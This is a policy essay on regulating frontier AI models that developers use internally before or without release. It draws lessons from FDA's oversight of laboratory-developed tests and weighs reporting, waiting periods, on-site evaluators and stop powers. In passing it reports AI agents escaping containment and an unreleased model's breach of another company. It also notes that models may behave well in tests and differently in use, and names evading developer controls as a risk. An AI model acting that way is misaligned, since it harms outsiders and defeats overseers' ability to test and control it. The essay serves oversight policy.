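A light rule or even a written exemption would satisfy this conclusion. A brief from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, goes further. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

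### Rules that wait for a sale

Device makers must submit a 510(k) application only for "commercial distribution", and Zinberg points out that FDA's definition of that phrase excludes transfers between sites of the same company. AI laws that require a report only on release have a similar gap.

There are good reasons to regulate a tool only once it is sold. A sale puts it in the hands of people who did not build it and cannot easily check it. Exempting internal tools also keeps the law manageable. The AI Now Institute observes that if every company that develops AI internally were part of the AI market, Walmart would be an AI company. Most models are also released eventually, and regulators could examine them then.

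Lawmakers can exclude Walmart from the rules by setting a threshold, as California did with computing power and revenue. The AI Now Institute distrusts computing thresholds because a system's risks depend heavily on where people use it, but even a crude threshold would exclude a supermarket's sales-forecasting system.

Waiting for release is harder to defend. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from the evaluator METR to compare the models that most Anthropic employees could use with those available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models led by an average of about five points on an index of capabilities. This is a rough calculation from a forum post, and it is unclear how much danger five points represents. But if the lead is real, regulators who checked models only at release would have been behind for seven months.

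Rules that start at release would also miss some models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff fear this about models their companies already hold. If a developer agrees with its staff and never releases such a model, the rules will never apply to it. LDTs had no real equivalent, since a laboratory that thought a test was too dangerous to sell would be unlikely to run it on patients. The first premise is therefore even stronger for AI than for LDTs.

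### Harm outside the company

An LDT's result always goes to a patient, while an internal AI system may serve nobody outside the company. The record of misleading tests is therefore not evidence that such a system would harm outsiders.

A skeptic could add that developers bear most of the harm from their own mistakes. If a model deletes a week's work, the company suffers the loss, so it has a strong reason to be careful. Ordinary laws on negligence and hacking cover much of the remaining harm.

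This argument is persuasive for routine office work. But the Hugging Face breach showed that an unreleased model can damage another company. The breach began in a hacking test with some safeguards off, so it is weak evidence about models doing routine work such as sorting invoices.

Theft could also make an in-house model dangerous to the public. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI models with drugs that never reached the market. Those drugs sit on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize them for another use. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's controls, even if the developer had stopped using it.

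Many internal systems will never affect an outsider, which is a good reason not to regulate them all. But where there is a danger, outsiders are in a worse position than patients, who at least know about the test and have a doctor who may question the result. People whom an internal model could harm probably don't know it exists, so a regulator can't rely on complaints from the public.

### Depending on being left alone

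FDA's restraint may not have been the main reason LDTs became a large industry. Advances in genetics and automation would probably have produced one under almost any rules. Calling internal AI use exempt is also misleading, because California and New York already have some rules for it.

FDA's policy influenced the industry's structure by giving companies a reason to test samples in their own labs instead of selling test kits. A law that burdens only released models gives developers a similar reason to keep a model in-house.

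The state laws narrow this gap, but they don't define "extensively", so an unwritten exemption could still develop. A developer might decide that a research team's use doesn't count as extensive. If no official objects, other developers may do the same, and after a few years they will have planned their work around that reading.

The third premise is weaker for AI in another respect. Some patients depended on a particular LDT because no other test existed. Developers depend on AI in their work, but they may replace their best model within months. FDA's exemption for existing tests would have mattered for decades, while an exemption for the AI models in use today would soon cover nothing important. Lawmakers who acted late on AI would therefore have an easier transition than FDA did, though companies that had organized their research around unrestricted use would still resist.

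### Old laws, new laws and software

The Texas ruling is one district court's decision, and agencies sometimes win cases that rest on old statutes. Five days before the ruling, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treated some kits of unassembled gun parts as firearms under a 1968 law. *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule* (Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud) cites that case as a sign that judges still owe some respect to other branches' interpretations of the law.

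An agency can close a gap this way, but counting on that would be unwise. FDA announced in 2010 that it would reconsider its policy on LDTs but did not issue a rule until 2024, and a court struck the rule down within a year. An agency that has left an activity alone for decades also has no record of enforcement to show a court.

Judge Jordan held that an LDT is a service, partly because it is not a physical thing and partly because nobody buys it. Whether the same reasoning would protect an AI model that a company runs in-house depends on the law in question.

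The reasoning would help a developer most if a regulator relied on an old law about products. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 applies to an "article" produced or distributed for consumers. A developer could argue that its model is not an article and that no consumer will have it. A laboratory test at least involves its own combination of chemicals and instruments, while a model is information stored on general-purpose computers. Bradley and colleagues ask whether FDA may now have to change its position even on medical products that consist only of software. If FDA's authority over software that companies sell is in doubt, old product laws are a poor basis for regulating software that companies don't sell.

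California's suit against OpenAI relies on old laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws mainly concern what the company did, so whether a model is a product matters much less. But they usually apply after something has gone wrong.

Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law that regulates an activity, such as training or using a model above a certain size. It already regulates laboratory services this way through CLIA. In August 2024, seven months before the Texas ruling, the AI Now Institute cited FDA's claim of authority over LDTs as an example of an ambiguity that courts could now resolve for themselves. It advised Congress to give any new AI agency express power to interpret unclear terms and decide major questions. This is good advice, though the institute acknowledges that a court could still rule that Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking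 power.

Congress would also have to define "internal" more carefully than the court defined "single laboratory", a phrase that Rubrum Advising's *A Court Vacates the LDT Rule, But Questions Remain for Test Developers* describes as unclear. An AI developer might share an unreleased model with a subsidiary, a cloud provider and several hundred contractors. Hiring a contractor could count as releasing the model if the law treated all of them as outsiders, but treating them all as internal could let a large part of the industry use the model without it counting as a release.

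The federal definition of a device does not bind state courts interpreting their own statutes, and *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies. The California and New York laws also mention internal use explicitly, so state officials don't have to interpret an older term to cover it. They could still repeat FDA's mistake on a smaller scale if they left "extensively" unexplained for ten years and then announced a broad reading. A state law is also more vulnerable to being overridden by Congress.

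### Laboratories already had CLIA

When FDA lost its case, laboratories still needed certificates, qualified directors and regular inspections. Frontier developers have no close equivalent. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 report, describes five practices:

- filtering the data on which a model trains;
- further training to change how the model behaves;
- monitoring how people use it;
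- controlling who has access; and
- evaluating it before deployment.

These are similar to a laboratory's own quality controls, but no government inspector regularly checks them, and no licensing board certifies the people in charge. The audits that Illinois requires come closest to this kind of outside oversight.

The practices in GovAI's report are meant to prevent extreme misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a developer may see less need to apply them to its own staff. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". After several AI agents escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at the legal research group LawAI, said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

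No federal law covers AI developers the way CLIA covers laboratories, which strengthens the case for a law on internal AI use. FDA's opponents could reply that another agency was already inspecting laboratories, but AI developers cannot make that argument. The lack of such a law might also help a future AI regulator in court, because Judge Jordan took CLIA as a sign that Congress had dealt with laboratories separately.

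An AI regulator would also have to build much of the system from nothing. Even proficiency testing would be hard to copy. A blood test works the same way when the sample comes from an inspector, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in actual use.

### Few developers, but no fixed purpose

FDA expected its rule to affect more than a thousand laboratories. Its experience with COVID-19 shows that a regulator with many tests to review can develop a backlog. According to a government audit that Zinberg cites, FDA had authorized 412 COVID-19 tests by the end of September 2021 but had not decided on requests for 370 more, of which 285 were LDTs.

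Frontier developers are few, and most are well known. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with a small number of large companies, which are easier to watch and can afford to comply. They add that cheaper training methods could let many smaller organizations enter the industry.

Close oversight of a few companies can still require a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A small industry might also have too much influence over its regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. If an AI regulator were funded the same way, most of its budget could come from four or five developers.

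A bigger obstacle to copying FDA is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. A reviewer can check how well a test for a cancer mutation works for its stated use, but the same AI model might write code and analyze contracts. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA's methods fit particular applications of AI best. For the underlying models, it suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and at least requiring clear documentation.

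Carpenter and Ezell examine what they call approval regulation, in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. They list conditions that help this work for medicines. For models used in-house, the result is mixed:

| Condition | Medicines | Models used in-house |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | Usually a molecule | Unclear, because the developer can keep changing the model |
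| Known companies | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Risks that tests can measure | Often, as with liver damage | Only partly, because some harms have never happened |
| Testing that regulators can see | Yes, because companies register their trials | Only if the law requires it |
| Development that is hard to hide | Yes, because doctors and insurers must recognize the drug | Partly, because large training runs need a lot of computing power |

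Risk would still be hard to measure even if developers shared everything. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, but they mostly look for problems they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A model's lack of a fixed purpose is somewhat easier to handle when only its developer uses it. A developer knows which employees have access to the model, can record what they ask it to do, and can limit it to certain tasks. A regulator could therefore review a specific use, such as writing training code at that company, more easily than every possible public use. This would help less if the model did something nobody had asked it to do.

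Withholding market approval also does not deter a company that doesn't plan to sell its model, so a regulator would need to control an earlier step. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, for certain changes to a model, or for operating a large data center.

FDA is also weaker after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed. An in-house model may change every week, so much of the oversight would have to come after the first approval.

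Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval might not exist yet, but that better testing and experience with other rules could create them. Their paper and the AI Now Institute's report still contain useful arguments about how approval works, but both date from 2024, so they are not evidence of what models or testing methods can do now.

### Useful tests and irreversible harms

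Light oversight of LDTs also had large benefits. The Congressional Research Service lists genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening tests as LDTs. Zinberg reports that laboratories had specialized tests for various cancer markers years before FDA-approved kits reached the general market. He adds that when FDA required authorization early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it stopped laboratories including the University of Washington's.

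If Congress had required full review of every in-house test in 1976, some useful tests would have arrived later or not at all. Internal AI use also has benefits, including for safety, because researchers need to use a new model to find out whether it is dangerous. If they had to prove that a model was safe before anyone could work with it, they might never collect the evidence.

This is a strong argument against heavy review, but a weaker one against making an explicit decision. Congress could have written an exemption for LDTs that required laboratories to list their tests and report serious errors. Most of the useful tests would probably have remained available under those rules, and researchers would know much more about the bad ones.

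A faulty LDT can hurt thousands of people, but it hurts them one at a time, so if someone reports the early cases, regulators can learn from them and stop the test. Some of the harms feared from AI would be very large and irreversible, so there might be no early cases to learn from. This favors acting before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't justify every restriction. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest rule just because someone can imagine AI ending the world.

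Carpenter and Ezell also describe how long drug regulation took to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but did not require companies to get approval first. The law began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as science improved and crises exposed gaps in the rules. Lawmakers could likewise start with light rules for AI and learn from them, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that, before regulators have learned enough, the worst harms could create conditions that are hard to escape.

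Acting early also means acting with less knowledge. A law on LDTs passed in 1976 would probably have described manual tests for local patients, and it would not have fit the tests laboratories developed later. But if that law had required laboratories to register their tests, FDA would have had decades of records to show Congress when it asked for a new law.

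## Proposals for reviewing AI before or during internal use

Registration is the mildest measure proposed for in-house AI. Others would require developers to report on unreleased models, wait before using them, let in outside evaluators, or stop when ordered. None of the proposals below is law, though Anthropic follows parts of some voluntarily.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made an early case for such measures. It argued that a developer's staff could misuse a model, that the model could behave in unintended ways, and that even storing a powerful model could be too risky if thieves might steal its weights. METR wanted evaluations to begin earlier in development.

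Lawmakers could make matters worse by regulating only a model's release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. If a law delays only the release, the developer can keep using the model to build a better one, while outsiders lose their chance to find out what it can do.

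### Reports on what is running in-house

California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice already call for some reporting on internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a common standard for those reports. A developer would write a report whenever it started using a "substantially more capable or riskier model" internally, and would have to argue that the model was safe to use. The report could generally cover only the most capable or riskiest model, which would keep the work manageable.

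In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) sort what developers might disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For a model that writes training code, a regulator might want to know how long it can work unaided, which teams rely on it, what keeps it off other companies' computers, and who can shut it down. Charnock and colleagues also weigh the risks of disclosing each kind of information. Their framework could be used for both public documents and confidential reports.

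A narrower proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require developers to tell the federal government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Of all internal uses, this one seems most likely to change what a company can do next.

All of these reports would start from the developer's description of its own systems. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the framework it proposed in June 2026, concedes that AI is advancing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient."

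Reports are useful even when lawmakers don't know what else to require. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a government that acts too soon may entrench a bad policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reports provide some of the missing evidence while lawmakers decide, and FDA never had that evidence for LDTs.

### Waiting before use

A waiting period would give people time to test a model before its developer relied on it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit on AI development rather than a pause. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

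The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model would build its successor without people intervening in or understanding the process. Staff could still use the new model for other work, such as looking for flaws in the company's software.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would bar nearly all internal use during the wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It could then test that version for safety, but staff could not use it for anything else until the wait ended. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the auditor could later confirm that the version in use was the one that had waited, without keeping a copy of it.

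The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems appear only when a model works for a long time or alongside many others. The developer could continue training in the meantime. annawang considered forbidding that too, but expected that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

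Critics mostly complain that the waits are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once rapid self-improvement began. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

The real delay would probably be shorter still, because during a wait researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

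Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives similar figures. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and both analyses rely on its forecasting, so their agreement adds little evidence. Lifland likes waiting periods but thinks they should be longer. He would rather pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

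These forecasts measure how late dangerous capabilities would arrive, but a wait can also give people time to evaluate a model and fix problems. Fourteen days looks too short for that. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU Code's advice that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. METR got access to GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1. A developer with a 14-day wait could start using a model for research before evaluations like these were finished. A 60-day wait would leave it about a month to fix what the evaluators found.

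Anthropic has separately put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lifland forecasts that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he suspects is a slight underestimate. But Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of those issues may have been trivial, but Lifland's forecast measures only when capabilities arrive, so it leaves out any benefit from fixing them.

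### Evaluators inside the company

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The November essay proposes making this a legal requirement. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether the company's safety practices were adequate and worked as the company described.

Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from published documents. An on-site evaluator could also notice a change to a model the week it happened, whereas a CLIA inspector visits a laboratory about every two years.

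Access alone does not let evaluators block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two company proposals. OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block a deployment, while Anthropic's June framework would let the government block or reverse one that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

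Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself. He notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A legal duty to admit evaluators could address this objection, particularly if someone other than the company chose them, but a voluntary arrangement can't because the company can end it.

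### The power to stop a model

Amodei would let the government block both the training and the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that prevented arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgment calls, because no one can yet measure the risks well. He still supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

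A draft federal bill from Anthropic is much narrower. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Politico reported in October that the company had presented the draft to lawmakers. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use.

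The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No known harm from the Hugging Face breach came close to either threshold. The department would have had no grounds to go to court unless an evaluator had foreseen far worse harm.

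As reported, the draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending a model's internal use under its framework, and would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. If Anthropic still supports the October draft, it should explain how that support fits with Amodei's position.

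Other opponents distrust the whole effort. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The accusation has some merit for a bill in which a developer proposes the threshold for stopping its own models. Mandatory testing and evaluators also cost a small company relatively more than a large one. The accusation is less convincing for the waiting period, which would delay the company with the most capable model and give its competitors time to catch up.

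*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the British government's powers over AI. One is "insufficient controls on internal pre-release deployment, training and containment", and another is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment. The UK AI Security Institute tests many models, but it is not a regulator, and developers cooperate voluntarily. The committee's suggestions include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

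Such a duty would be hard to enforce against internal use abroad. The committee itself notes that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms, which are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could set conditions on selling a model in the UK, but it would have little bargaining power over a model that a Californian company uses only internally.

### One model under different rules

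Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 1 and wants its engineers to start using it that day to write training code. It updates the model every 14 days and never releases it. There will have been seven versions by day 90 and 27 after a year.

Under the first design, the law requires approval but the regulator doesn't enforce the requirement, which is how FDA treated LDTs. Engineers use each of the seven versions as soon as it is ready. The company is breaking the law, and the regulator may not know the model exists.

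Suppose a regulator requires a model to wait 60 days for approval, and every update restarts the wait. If the company updates the model every two weeks, no version ever reaches day 60, so the company's engineers can never use it unless the updates stop.

The company could turn the ban into a delay by keeping a copy of each version and letting each one wait separately, as annawang's proposal allows. Version 1 would become available on day 61, version 2 on day 75 and version 3 on day 89. Engineers would always be working with a model 60 to 73 days old. The regulator would still have to review 27 versions of a single model each year. If each review took four weeks, two would always be in progress.

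Under certification, the regulator checks the company's staff, security and testing procedures. The company then approves its own versions, much as a CLIA laboratory adds a test. Its engineers can start using a new version on day 1, but if inspectors came every two years, the company could go through 53 versions between visits.

Quarterly reports also let the engineers start on day 1. The first report, on day 90, covers seven versions, six of which the company has already replaced. If version 2 had a serious fault, the regulator would read about it 75 days after engineers began using that version, unless a separate rule required the company to report it sooner.

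| Design | Engineers can start | Versions used by day 90 | What the regulator sees before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required but not enforced | Day 1 | 7 | Nothing |
| Approval, with every update restarting the 60-day wait | Never, unless updates stop | 0 | Versions that the company soon abandons |
| Approval, with a separate 60-day wait for each version | Day 61 | 3 | Each version |
| Certification of the developer | Day 1, if already certified | 7 | The company's procedures |
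| Quarterly reports | Day 1 | 7 | Nothing |

Requiring review only for significant changes would avoid most of the trouble with approval. Suppose each update raises the model's score on an agreed test by 4%, and a new review is due once the score is 15% above that of the last version sent for review. Three updates raise it by 12.5% and four by 17% (1.04^4 ≈ 1.17), so every fourth update needs a review. The regulator would get seven versions in the first year instead of 27.

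Each new version has to be compared with the last version reviewed, not just the one before it, or small updates could again add up unnoticed. The proposal by annawang compares new models with the last one that completed its waiting period.

A model that already scores 90 out of 100 on a test cannot raise its score by 15%, however much more capable it becomes. If the rule relied on percentage improvement, the regulator would need the power to replace a test that had become too easy.

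### Choices for the drafter

The drafter first has to choose what event brings a model under the law. Release won't work for a model that the company never releases, and at the start of training there is nothing to test yet. First internal use seems the best trigger, but the drafter also has to decide whether testing counts as use. Both waiting-period proposals allow safety testing, but the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Any exemption for testing should therefore have conditions, such as a secure environment and a duty to stop when an alarm goes off.

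Models already in use need a separate rule. An exemption like the one FDA planned for existing tests would leave few models unreviewed after a year or two, because companies replace AI models so quickly. The law could let engineers keep using their current model while requiring the company to list it and report incidents. The exemption should cover only models in use by a date well before the law takes effect, since otherwise companies would have a reason to rush new ones into service the month before.

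The drafter should define a significant change by more than test scores. A company could give a model permission to alter the software that runs the company's data centers without changing the model's weights. The hash and scores would stay the same, but a mistake could do far more damage. Maheshwari and colleagues' trigger would cover this change because it includes models that are "riskier" as well as more capable. A short list of examples, like the one FDA wrote for modified tests, would help and should include new permissions and tools.

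Some models may be needed urgently, such as a newly trained one that could stop a harmful model from attacking hospitals' computers. In such an emergency, annawang would let the auditor release one named version early, for that incident only, and have the standards body or legislature confirm or revoke the decision afterward. Congress should settle this in advance to avoid a delay like the one with COVID-19 tests. The exception also has to be narrow. The law should not treat falling behind a competitor as an emergency, even if the company feels that it is one.

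A review requirement also needs reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology found that policymakers had yet to create much of what OpenAI's proposal depended on, including definitions of its thresholds and institutions to assess the models. Until there are enough reviewers, the drafter must decide what happens when a review runs late. Keeping the model on hold would in effect ban it because the regulator lacks staff, while letting the company go ahead would in effect approve it because the regulator is slow. A fixed waiting period ends on a known date, but that date may arrive before anyone has finished testing the model.

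Private evaluators could supply some of the capacity, and the law would then have to say who chooses and pays them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and would rate and assign them so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. The October draft would let companies pay evaluators as long as the amount did not depend on the result. But an evaluator paid the same for a good or bad report may still want the company's business next year, so the assignment system is worth keeping.

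Confidentiality is harder to manage for AI than for LDTs. Dunn's bill would put a summary of every test's performance on a public website, which would help doctors and do laboratories little harm. But a full description of how a developer guards an unreleased model could help someone steal it. Maheshwari and colleagues propose sending information about insider threats only to regulators. The public could still learn that a model exists, when staff began using it, roughly what they use it for and whether it has caused a serious incident. Companies may object that even this would help competitors, but a short delay before publication would address most of that concern.

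A government office that held copies of every developer's best model would also become a target for theft, and a more attractive one than any single developer. Reviewers could avoid this by testing models on the developer's own computers and keeping only the results and a hash of each model.
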